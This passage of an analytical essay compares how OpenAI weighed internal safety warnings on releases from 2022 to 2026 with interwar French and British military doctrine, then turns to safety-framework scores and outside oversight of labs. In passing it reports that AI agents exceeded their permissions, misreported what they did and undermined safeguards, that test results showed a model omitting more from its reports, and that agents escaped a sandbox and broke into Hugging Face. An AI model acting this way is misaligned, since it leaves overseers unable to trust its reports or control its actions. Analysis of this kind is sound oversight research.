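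In this case, OpenAI had written down in advance what level of hacking ability would require stronger protection. Its staff could slow the work in August because they could not rule out that level, without having to prove that Astra had reached it. But the framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient. The company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it published that judgement.

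Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, took a different line that month, insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both faced scrutiny because experimental models had breached their safeguards. This shows that two labs under similar public pressure could reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. It does not show that Anthropic overrode a warning from its own staff, since it may have had better safeguards.

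### What separates the releases that stopped from those that went ahead?

The table compares the six release decisions. "Cost of delay" is a judgement based on the circumstances, because OpenAI has not published its own estimates.

| Decision | Form of the warning | Timing | Who held decision rights | Cost of delay | Recent public incident? | Outcome | One-off or standing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
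| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No review took place beforehand | Board found out after the test began | Joint OpenAI and Microsoft board, on paper | A later start for the new Bing | No | Test ran and a wider launch followed | Neither known |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' impressions, against good user figures | Before release | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Low, for an update to an existing product | No | Released, then withdrawn | Standing: a promise to block launches over behaviour |
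| Open-weight model, July 2025 | A general need for more tests | About a week before launch | OpenAI; Altman announced the delay | A missed public date | Yes, but of another kind (GPT-4o) | Delayed, then released | One-off |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Test results against a written threshold | Weeks before release | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from its safety group | High, for a new flagship | Yes | Delayed, then released with safeguards | Both: a one-off delay and lasting monitoring |
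| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results against an unpublished bar | Shortly before an October launch | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Moderate, since GPT-6 Astra was new | Yes | Cancelled | One-off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Test results showing more omissions in reports | Before release | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Higher, since the flagship was ageing | Yes | Released | None known |

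Six decisions are too few to separate this many possible causes, especially since several changed together between 2025 and 2026. All six also involve OpenAI's models, so any pattern may reflect one company's habits. The sample is also skewed, because everyone can see a bad release, but outsiders rarely hear about it when a lab listens to a warning early and quietly drops a plan. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported it. There may be many more successful warnings than the table shows.

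Numbers seem to help a warning most when the company has already agreed what it will do if they are bad. The written threshold for hacking settled this for GPT-6 Astra, and Jain's "bar" may have done so for GPT-6.1 Astra. Numbers alone do not explain which warnings stop a release. They could explain the contrast between GPT-4o, where testers had only a feeling, and GPT-6.1 Astra, where staff had test results. But Altman delayed the open-weight model without citing any result, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite an unfavourable one.

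The Hugging Face incident must also have made a difference. Two of the three clear interventions came within three months of it, and by September Altman was publicly calling for slower AI development. It would have been embarrassing to launch a model known to exceed its permissions so soon after agents had broken into another company. Still, the open-weight delay came a year before the incident, and Anthropic did not see its own troubles as a reason to slow down. A public incident probably makes managers more willing to listen to warnings but doesn't help them decide which ones to act on.

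Delay would also have done OpenAI less harm in September. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong new model, and OpenAI apparently still had GPT-6.1 Sol to offer at its conference. By mid-November, GPT-6 Astra was almost eleven weeks old. Even after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, by 62 points to 65, on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that 凤凰网 cites. This difference would explain why similar doubts had less effect in November. It does not explain GPT-4o, because holding back a routine update would have done OpenAI very little harm.

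The ability to reverse a release may explain that case better. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it could never recall an open-weight model. A manager who expects to be able to undo a mistake has less reason to act on a vague worry. That expectation is partly wrong for agents, because a lab can switch off a model that oversteps its permissions but cannot undo what the model has already done on other people's computers.

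Perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra was whether the fault would annoy customers. GPT-4o's flattery pleased users, at least for a while, so the testers' warning conflicted with the company's commercial figures. But a business that hands work to an agent does not want it to use tools without permission and then misreport what it did, so in September the safety staff and the sales staff had reason to want the same thing. If this made the difference, GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that a warning would stop the release of a model that customers loved. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team that week, was not reassured either. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

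The GPT-4o testers may have had more influence than they seemed to at the time. After that failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and sixteen months later it cancelled a launch partly because of deception. Jain did not mention the promise in the remarks that Reuters quoted, so the connection is only an inference. If the inference is right, the warning that OpenAI overrode in 2025 led to a standing change that helped a later warning succeed. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra has not yet led to a similar published rule.

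## Does an organisation's culture decide which warnings it can hear?

OpenAI trusted its measurements over its testers' unease about GPT-4o, perhaps because people who work with numbers all day may not regard a feeling as evidence. Money and deadlines don't explain the decision very well, but this habit of mind might. Political scientists who study armed forces have long argued over whether such habits cause organisations to dismiss warnings or merely accompany other causes, such as budgets and ambition.

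### Why armies cling to a way of fighting

Organisation theory can explain why armies resist warnings with little reference to culture. A large army depends on routines because thousands of people who have never met must be able to predict what the others will do. A new way of fighting disrupts those routines, threatens the standing of senior officers, whose expertise is in the old way, and may give politicians an opening to interfere. On this theory, an officer who warns that the doctrine is wrong will meet resistance whatever the army's traditions.

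In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tested organisation theory against balance-of-power theory, which holds that states respond to the strength of their rivals, and found balance-of-power theory more useful. But he and Jack Snyder, who studied the armies of 1914, also used organisation theory to predict that armed forces left to themselves would prefer offensive doctrines, because these justify bigger budgets, bring prestige and let commanders fight to their own plan.

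Elizabeth Kier disputes this in her chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996). She accepts that armies want certainty, money and independence, but argues that these wants do not favour any particular doctrine. A defensive plan can reduce uncertainty just as well as an offensive one. It may also protect an army's independence better, since foreign ministries take a close interest in any plan to invade a neighbour.

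Her British example fits poorly with the theory that armies adopt offensive doctrines to win money. In the 1930s the British Army was the lowest financial priority of the three services. It had led the development of offensive armoured warfare in the 1920s, and no politician was pressing it to stay on the defensive, yet it chose a defensive doctrine. Generals also did not always ask for as much money as they could get. In 1936 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, requested nine billion francs, and the left-wing government thought this too little and added five billion.

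For Kier, what the theory lacks is organisational culture. Two armies may want certainty equally and still disagree about which plan provides it.

### The French army and its one-year soldiers

Kier's main case begins with a French political quarrel over who should serve in the army, which had little to do with Germany. The right, which remembered the workers' revolt of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, wanted long-service professionals who would obey orders in a domestic crisis. The left feared that such an army would turn on the republic, and preferred citizens who served briefly. Centre and left-wing parties won control of parliament in 1924 and began to reorganise the army. In 1928 the left and its republican allies cut compulsory service to one year.

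The army objected and lost, so it had to decide what one-year soldiers could do. Its leaders thought these soldiers could do very little. General Maxime Weygand believed they could not operate modern equipment, and General Eugène Debeney thought the mass of reservists fit only for the second echelon. Marshal Philippe Pétain called the professional army "above all an offensive instrument", which implied that conscripts were not meant for offensives. From 1929, French war plans were openly defensive. The army adopted the methodical battle, in which commanders moved every unit on a strict timetable and troops had little need to improvise.

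In Kier's account, a domestic political dispute led to a shorter term of service, and the army then adopted a defensive doctrine because of what it believed about short-service soldiers. That belief is the cultural part of the explanation, and Kier has to show that the doctrine would have been different without it.

She first rules out two simpler explanations. German strength cannot explain the timing, because the plans turned defensive four years before Hitler took power and six before Germany brought back conscription. French officers also came out of the First World War without agreeing on defence, which counts against the more popular explanation, the slaughter of that war. Their plans in the 1920s were to carry a war into Germany and cut the country in two. Marshal Ferdinand Foch said that building a "Wall of China" along the frontier would commit France to defeat. General Guillemaut,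 who attacked Pétain's scheme for a fortified frontier at the Superior Council of War in 1926, warned that such a wall could end up determining every war plan.

Those internal warnings reached the most senior soldiers in France but failed at the fourth of the five steps from warning to rule, when the people with authority had to act. Kier argues that the 1928 vote then made the offensive alternative inconceivable to officers who had recently been planning it.

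Before 1914, the French and German armies held different views of reservists. General Joseph Joffre refused to mix reserve formations into his active units, while the German army intended to use its reservists in the same way as its regular troops. French intelligence correctly reported to headquarters that the Germans would put reservists in the front line. French commanders could not imagine reservists leading an attack, or believe that any sensible army would use them thatway, so they dismissed the reports. As a result, they underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 soldiers. This is the clearest example in Kier's chapter of a culture blocking a warning.

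The comparison is less clear for the years between the wars. At the Versailles peace talks, Britain insisted on limiting Germany to a professional army, so the German officers who developed mobile warfare in the 1920s commanded the long-service troops that French officers thought an attack required. But Germany brought back conscription in March 1935, and by 1938 its army was five times as large as in 1932, according to *Interwar*, a history of how Britain and the Commonwealth prepared for the Second World War. Many of the men who attacked France in 1940 therefore cannot have been long-service soldiers. This counts against the French belief, although the newer soldiers had learned from a professional core.

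### Is culture just another name for the outcome?

A sceptic can object that Kier's argument is circular. If the evidence that French officers believed in defence is that they adopted a defensive doctrine, the belief can't explain the doctrine. Officers who had opposed the cut in service also had a motive to belittle one-year soldiers, because doing so strengthened the case for longer service. Weygand and Debeney both had a stake in the question when they complained about the conscripts, Weygand in a 1932 report on the state of the army and Debeney in a 1933 article on whether France should have a national or a professional army.

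Kier replies with cases in which the belief harmed the people who held it. The French army underestimated its enemy in 1914, long before the vote on one-year service, and no army gains by doing that. Her other example is Charles de Gaulle, who campaigned in the 1930s for seven armoured divisions manned by 100,000 professionals, each serving six years. He knew that parliament would almost certainly refuse a professional force. If his low opinion of conscripts had been a bargaining position, he could have dropped it to get his tanks, but he never did.

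She also needs to show that the belief didn't just reflect France's circumstances, and the Versailles talks are some evidence that it didn't. France and Britain both wanted a weak Germany but recommended opposite ways to keep it weak. The French proposed that Germany should have only conscripts, because they thought conscripts less dangerous. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, worried that conscription would give Germany two million trained men in ten years.

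This answers the charge of circularity well but not completely, because the generals of 1914 were not the high command of 1928, and de Gaulle was one unusual officer. Private letters and training manuals from before the vote would be stronger evidence of what the army as a whole believed. Kier recommends such sources for studying a military culture, and suggests looking for the ideas that its members treat as taboo.

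Douglas Porch makes a different objection in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a review of Kier's later book. He argues that France and Britain lost because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because the doctrines were flawed. If he is right, French culture matters less to the defeat of 1940, but Kier could still be right about why the army chose its doctrine.

French officers in the 1930s knew that Germany was a danger and had been preparing for it since 1919, but their culture limited the remedies they would consider. When de Gaulle proposed a specialised corps, the high command replied that it would split the army in two and drain the conscript units of their best officers. The officers would not plan an attack without a professional army, which the left would not accept. In Kier's account, politicians set the constraint and the army's culture determined the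 response. The officers' belief that an attack required a professional army might therefore have had much less influence if the 1928 vote had gone differently.

### The Kirke Committee

The British Army asked for criticism of itself in 1932, when a committee of five major-generals and two brigadiers under Lieutenant-General Walter Kirke examined the lessons of the First World War. According to *Reasonable Latitude* (McCook, 2023), a history of how the Army's signallers learned and adapted, the committee had to identify the main lessons and judge whether the Army had applied them properly in its manuals and training.

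They called the Army's organisation and equipment "obviously unsuited for war" against even a second-class enemy. They thought that training paid too little attention to surprise and that the Army's methods were apt to be too stereotyped. In their view, communications were the "crux of the matter", because a commander who does not know what is happening cannot make a useful plan. They recommended that the Army develop wireless and, except for the artillery, abandon telephone cable forward of brigade headquarters, where shells and tracked vehicles would cut it. They also warned that the Turks had apparently jammed British wireless at Gaza.

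The Army had appointed the committee itself, so it cannot have had much trouble noticing the problem or getting the findings to people in authority. It even included the recommendations in the 1935 edition of the Field Service Regulations, its main doctrinal manual. The wireless proposal failed at the last step, turning a written rule into a lasting change. In 1936 another committee, under Lieutenant-General Sir Henry Jackson, made telegraph and telephone lines the normal means of communication everywhere except in armoured formations, and kept wireless for emergencies.

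McCook reports that historians attribute the reversal mainly to money, because the committee felt obliged to recommend what the Army could provide without much extra equipment or manpower. Culture seems a weaker explanation. Many British officers had distrusted wireless before 1914, but Jackson had commanded a division in the First World War whose staff concluded in 1918 that cable was impossible in mobile warfare and that the Army must rely on wireless, motorcycle messengers and liaison officers. Jackson therefore had every opportunity to know the lesson. Simon Godfrey, one of the historians, believes that the committee's decision badly damaged the British force in France in 1940. McCook adds that the Army's old-fashioned messengers nevertheless proved useful in the retreat to Dunkirk, when more advanced systems could not keep up.

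Historians disagree about how much the Army needed Kirke. In *Victory to Defeat*, Richard Dannatt and Robert Lyman take the traditional view. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, they argue that the Army buried the lessons of the war for years and did not assess them itself until 1932. French (2001), in *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, rejects this. He finds that the general staff kept developing its doctrine through the 1920s and had already written the lessons into it, but failed to give the Army a common understanding of what the doctrine meant.

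The evidence on training favours French's account. The British general staff issued four editions of the Field Service Regulations between the wars, while the French and German armies issued two editions of their equivalents, according to *Interwar*. All four British editions required infantry, tanks and artillery to fight together, and the Kirke Committee endorsed that principle. But British brigades and divisions had only five weeks a year for manoeuvres, whereas the German army held annual exercises for entire corps (formations of several divisions) from 1926. None of the officers who led Britain's major formations in 1939 and 1940 had practised doing so in peacetime manoeuvres. Lack of money and space was partly to blame, though *Interwar* also faults officers for giving training too low a priority. An officer could therefore have read and agreed with everything in the manual without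 ever practising it.

In *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, Searle considers British thinking about tanks coherent and innovative until 1935, when the Army suppressed a new tank training manual and chose to mechanise the cavalry rather than expand its tank corps. The best British example of an institution watering down criticism, though, comes from after Dunkirk. A committee on the defeat had a draft report ready in early July 1940, when a German invasion seemed imminent. SWW Research reports that officials weakened many of the findings as the draft passed through the bureaucracy, and the Army did not publish it until October. Meanwhile, the head of the Army had assured Lord Gort, who had commanded the defeated force, that the report would not fundamentally change the Army's structure.

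### Two accounts of what is wrong at the labs

Critics who blame the culture of AI labs tend to give one of two explanations. The first is that labs are used to shipping a product and correcting it afterwards, as software companies generally do. David Robinson made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI, which he said sprinted from launch to launch. The second is that a lab's leaders sincerely accept that AI is dangerous but believe they must stay in front, because somebody less careful would otherwise take their place. Anthropic has long defended itself with a version of this argument, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded companies should be among those building it.

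The two cultures would filter out different warnings. Managers who expect to correct mistakes later are likely to respond to faults they can measure or that customers will notice, and to discount vague worries about a product they can withdraw. They are likely to be more careful with one they cannot withdraw. OpenAI treated GPT-4o and its open-weight model differently, which fits this prediction fairly well.

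Managers who believe their lab must lead the field will probably welcome a warning that comes with a technical fix and resist one that implies stopping while rivals carry on. They may agree with everything a staff member tells them about a danger and still not change the plan. They would then resemble the French high command, which also took the threat seriously but could not accept the proposed remedy.

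The companies can fairly reply that they can listen to a warning and still decide to carry on. OpenAI can point to the launch it cancelled in September and the research it has delayed. If Anthropic was right in August that its safeguards were solid enough, its decision to continue is not evidence about its culture. Both diagnoses also rest largely on a few well-known episodes and the opinions of people who left.

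### What can safety frameworks reveal about a culture?

The most systematic evidence covering more than one company comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

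| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Governing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Best existing score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every point. Its governance score of 75 per cent is far above the median of 20, so most labs could improve a great deal by adopting rules that a competitor has already written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry. But the gap in governance is harder to excuse that way, because a company doesn't need new science to decide who may stop a project.

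Only a small part of these figures reflects speak-up culture, meaning whether staff feel able to raise concerns and expect managers to respond. The governance score combines risk culture with decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board oversight and transparency. A lab could score well by appointing a risk officer and an audit team while its engineers kept their doubts to themselves. Anthropic's 49 per cent therefore does not show that its staff speak more freely than OpenAI's.

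The scores are more informative about what happens to a concern after someone raises it. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. An engineer at such a company may be willing to speak up but not know whom to tell, or may end up telling the manager whose project is at risk.

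The frameworks also show which dangers each company has prepared itself to recognise. Most cover between two and four known types of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the twelve scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The Canadian company Cohere explicitly excludes the danger of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, on the grounds that research into it lacks mature methods. That may be a reasonable view of the research, but the same rule applied generally would exclude most early warnings, because the first person to notice a new danger seldom has a mature method for studying it.

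But staff may fail to recognise a risk even when their lab has a written category for it. OpenAI had the highest score for identifying risks, partly because its framework tracked several kinds of autonomous behaviour separately. One of them was undermining safeguards, which is at least close to what OpenAI's agents were doing when they set off the alert of 27 June. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

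Companies do not always keep their written promises either. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of company conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The scores are getting out of date too, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and OpenAI published new governance rules in May.

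So, like the Field Service Regulations, the frameworks are good evidence of what an organisation has officially accepted but weak evidence of what its people will do under pressure. Two patterns in them do bear on the rival diagnoses. Companies often promise to develop a protection later instead of specifying it now, as one would expect from people used to correcting things afterwards. Several also judge a risk partly by what their competitors are doing, which is consistent with a company believing it must lead. Neither pattern proves that the culture exists, because a cautious lawyer might have chosen the same wording to avoid liability.

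Anonymous staff surveys would come closer to measuring speak-up culture if several labs asked the same questions and repeated them over time. The most useful question would be whether staff had kept quiet about something that worried them, and why. The surveys would still miss people who had already resigned in frustration, so a lab's results could improve simply because its critics had left.

### How could anyone tell culture from incentives?

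Kier's two tests also apply to AI labs. A belief is probably sincere if people act on it even when doing so harms them, and probably cultural if others in the same position believe something else. The GPT-4o release partly passes the first test, since OpenAI had little to gain from it and suffered damage to its reputation. The release therefore looks like an honest mistake about what counts as evidence.

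If OpenAI applied a looser standard to GPT-6.2 Astra than to GPT-6.1 Astra, incentives are a more likely reason than culture. The company's commercial position had changed in the fifty days between the two decisions, but its culture could hardly have changed that quickly. Jackson's decision on wireless in 1936 was similar. His own staff had learned the lesson, but he set it aside when money was short.

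The second test requires two labs under the same pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to that in August 2026, when only OpenAI slowed down. This would be good evidence of a cultural difference if their safeguards were equally strong, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

A lab could run a better test on its own records by comparing how often staff explain away alerts about research models with no launch date and alerts about products close to release. If the rates were equal, deadlines could not be the main cause, and a shared assumption about alerts would be the better explanation. If staff explained away alerts mainly when a launch was near, the problem would be the schedule. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule should produce the records needed for this test. The research model behind most of the damage in July had no release date, which slightly supports the cultural explanation.

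Even a careful comparison might mislead, because incentives can create a culture. Engineers who learn under deadline pressure to treat alerts as noise may go on doing so when nothing is due. A comparison therefore needs to check whether the habit survives after the pressure has gone. Kier found such a lasting habit in the RAF. Air forces between the wars had a good reason to promote strategic bombing. It justified a separate service, since neither an army nor a navy could do it. The RAF won its independence fairly easily but remained devoted to bombing long after it needed the argument. The French air force, which was still fighting for independence, was only half-hearted about bombing.

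## Can outside authority force a change?

The RAF's greatest success came in 1940, when its fighters denied Germany control of the air over Britain. Posen and Rosen disagree about why a force devoted to bombing had the fighter defences to do this. Posen credits politicians for overruling the airmen in time. Rosen replies that the airmen had begun building the defences themselves and that politicians only sped up the work. Boards, courts and governments are now trying to change how AI labs work, so it matters whether outsiders can start a change or only speed up one that insiders have already begun.

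### Posen's case for civilian intervention

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen starts from organisation theory's prediction that armed forces resist change. Their resistance is hard to overcome in peacetime because they face few real tests then, so he expects major change to follow a defeat or come from outside.

Politicians have the authority to force a change in military doctrine but usually leave it alone. The subject is technical, officers control most of the information, and a minister who quarrels with them may lose. A growing foreign threat gives politicians more reason to step in, because a doctrine that doesn't fit the country's foreign policy could now lead to defeat in war. Those who do step in can see what is wrong with a plan but can't write a better one, so they need a maverick officer to do it. In Posen's account, Hitler had Guderian and the British government had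 Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. French politicians decided how long conscripts would serve but left doctrine to the army, which kept to the methodical battle.

If Posen is right, when an internal warning fails at the fourth step because the people with decision rights decline to act, an outsider who outranks them can give it a second hearing. But the outsider has to hear about the warning and be able to judge it.

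### How Britain came to have enough fighters

The Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, believed that the best defence against bombers was to bomb the enemy harder. A 1923 home defence plan provided for 35 bomber squadrons and only 17 fighter squadrons. Politicians largely shared the belief. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

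By 1937 the German air force was growing quickly, and the Air Staff asked for 90 squadrons of bombers and 38 of fighters. The request went to Sir Thomas Inskip, a barrister whom the government had made minister for the co-ordination of defence. He was reviewing all military spending, and in December he advised the Cabinet to put fighters first. He reasoned that Germany would need a quick victory, while Britain could expect to win a long war if it survived the opening months. He concluded that the RAF's first task was to prevent a knock-out blow rather than deliver one. The air minister, Lord Swinton, objected on the Air Staff's behalf, but the Cabinet sided with Inskip.

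Inskip also preferred fighters because they cost far less than heavy bombers. The Treasury had limited spending on rearmament, and fighters let the government show a larger air force for the money. A minister with a bigger budget might never have challenged the Air Staff.

Dowding had led Fighter Command since its creation in July 1936. Under his system, radar stations on the coast detected incoming aircraft and observers followed them inland. Both telephoned their reports to control rooms, where staff plotted the raids on a map and directed fighters towards them by radio. This let fighters wait on the ground until controllers needed them, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on patrol.

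In May 1940, as France was collapsing and asking for more British fighters, Dowding warned the Air Ministry in a letter that he was down to the equivalent of 36 squadrons, while its own last estimate of the force needed to defend Britain was 52. Winston Churchill's government sent some further help, then ruled within days that no more fighters should leave the country. Dowding's superiors could not easily dismiss the 52 as one man's anxiety, because they had agreed it themselves. OpenAI's written threshold for hacking ability helped its staff in much the same way when they slowed GPT-6 Astra.

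The German air force attacked Britain from July 1940 but failed to destroy Fighter Command, and in September Hitler postponed the invasion. The result vindicated the decision to build fighters, though that decision may not have been enough on its own. British pilots who baled out over their own country could fly again, while German pilots who did so became prisoners, and German commanders made serious mistakes in choosing targets.

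### Rosen's reply

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argues that the RAF had already begun the innovation that Posen credits to civilians. The dates support him. By 1918, London's defenders had linked observers, telephones, a control room and fighters, and the RAF kept a version of that system through the 1920s. By the end of 1934, the Air Ministry was asking manufacturers for eight-gun fighters. In June 1936 it ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires, eighteen months before Inskip's review.

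Radar also came first. In February 1935, scientists showed near Daventry that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its position. Dowding, then in charge of RAF research, supported the work, and the Treasury approved a chain of about twenty stations in August 1937. Dowding was a poor example of a maverick at that stage, because he sat on the Air Council, which ran the RAF. Rosen thinks that true mavericks are more likely to annoy their colleagues than to convert them, and that change needs respected senior officers.

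Posen's defenders can answer that a few promising projects do not amount to a doctrine. The Air Staff was developing good fighters in 1937 but still wanted more than twice as many bomber squadrons as fighter squadrons. After Inskip's intervention and the Munich crisis of September 1938, a new plan raised the number of fighter squadrons from 38 to 50 and cut the number of bomber squadrons from 90 to 85. This was a real shift, though the Air Staff remained committed to bombing.

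Rosen and Posen are partly explaining different things. Rosen better explains where the system came from, while Posen better explains why Britain gave it priority. They still disagree about what the Air Staff would have bought in 1938 and 1939 if Inskip had not intervened, which two kinds of record could settle. The Air Staff's internal papers might show whether it was ready to sacrifice fighters when money ran short. Factory records might show whether Hawker and Supermarine, which made the Hurricane and the Spitfire, could have built aircraft any faster or slower. If both firms were already working at full capacity, a change in official priorities made less difference than Posen's argument requires.

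Even then, somebody would have to decide who counts as a civilian. Civil servants inside the Air Ministry proposed the committee that promoted radar, and its members were mostly scientists, led by the chemist Sir Henry Tizard. These civil servants and scientists were neither politicians forcing a change on the RAF nor officers reforming it.

Inskip's success depended heavily on that earlier work. If he had demanded fighters in December 1937 with no radar chain under construction and no modern fighter in production, he would have had little to show by the summer of 1940. Outsiders seem most effective at expanding work that insiders have already started.

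### Divided masters and unprompted change

In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), the political scientist Deborah Avant compares the British Army in Malaya with the US Army in Vietnam to explain why civilian intervention works in some countries and fails in others. British soldiers answered to a Cabinet that controlled Parliament, and they adapted fairly readily to fighting guerrillas. American soldiers answered to both the president and Congress, and an organisation that answers to two authorities can often satisfy the less demanding one. When President Kennedy pressed the Army in the early 1960s to take guerrilla war seriously, its leaders could carry on preparing for a conventional war in Europe, which Congress had long supported and which had earned them their promotions.

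Kimberly Zisk's *Engaging the Enemy* (1993) raises a different difficulty for Posen. She studied how Soviet officers responded to changes in Western doctrine between 1955 and 1991. When NATO began planning to fight for longer with conventional weapons before using nuclear ones, Soviet officers debated the change and revised their own plans without waiting for orders from political leaders. On her account, officers care about winning the next war as well as about budgets and routine, so a foreign threat can directly prompt them to change their plans.

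Her argument weakens one of Posen's best pieces of evidence. British air defence improved as Germany grew stronger, as he predicts, but it would also have improved if the airmen had been responding to Germany on their own. Only a case in which the threat grew and politicians did not intervene could distinguish the two explanations.

### Who has authority over the labs?

AI labs have more masters than the US Army did. The table lists the main ones, with the position in early December 2026.

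| Authority | Power | Information | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | What managers and a few insiders told it | Dismissal reversed; most of the directors behind it left |
| OpenAI's safety committee, under the 2025 commitments | Can halt a release | Company papers and access to board meetings | At least two delayed models, dates unknown |
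| California, under SB 53 | Can seek fines | Reports of the gravest incidents; whistleblowers | New published frameworks; no known fine |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Can demand information, restrict sales and impose fines | Incident reports; whistleblowers | No ruling |
| California court | Can order changes and impose penalties | Evidence from both sides | Case at an early stage |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents and testimony | What companies hand over | No finding |
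| White House, under the Accord | None in law | Whatever companies and auditors share | Deadlines agreed, none yet due |

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors were unusually free to dismiss him because their legal duty was to a nonprofit's mission, not to investors. They also had help from Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, who had given the independent directors a long memo of complaints about Altman.

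More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether commercial interests defeated a safety warning in this case. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

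Either way, the board had complete formal authority but could not make its decision last. Inskip never faced this problem, because RAF officers who disliked his priorities could complain or resign one by one, but they could not move together to another air force and take the RAF's knowledge with them. A board that wants to overrule a lab's managers needs the support of enough staff to keep the lab running, and must usually win that support before acting.

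### What OpenAI promised California

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed California to consent, or at least not to object. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose that can raise money from investors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the commitments the state obtained in return for not objecting.

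The deal's safety terms are strong on paper. On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI's business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the board of the business, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

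The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman partly answers him. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, welcomes this testimony but points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why the delays happened. They may have come before the agreement with California, since the committee existed before it.

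The committee's role in the summer of 2026 is just as unclear. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier behaviour. The committee's power to halt releases may not have covered tests of an unreleased model. It also has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might have covered restarting the tests on 7 July, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

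It is also unclear whether the committee could use such a right quickly. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the business. By September, OpenAI had also not named the second director who was supposed to serve only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires this appointment within one year of the restructuring.

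California secured regular contact with OpenAI but has limited means of checking what the company tells it. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not safety incidents. The attorney general said he was relying solely on information from OpenAI. If that information proves false, the state may have grounds to reopen the deal. By May 2026, a coalition of more than fifty labour, charitable and civic groups had asked it to do so, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

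### Reporting laws in California and Europe

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within fifteen days of discovering it. The Hugging Face break-in apparently did not qualify. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it makes an exception for safety evaluations.

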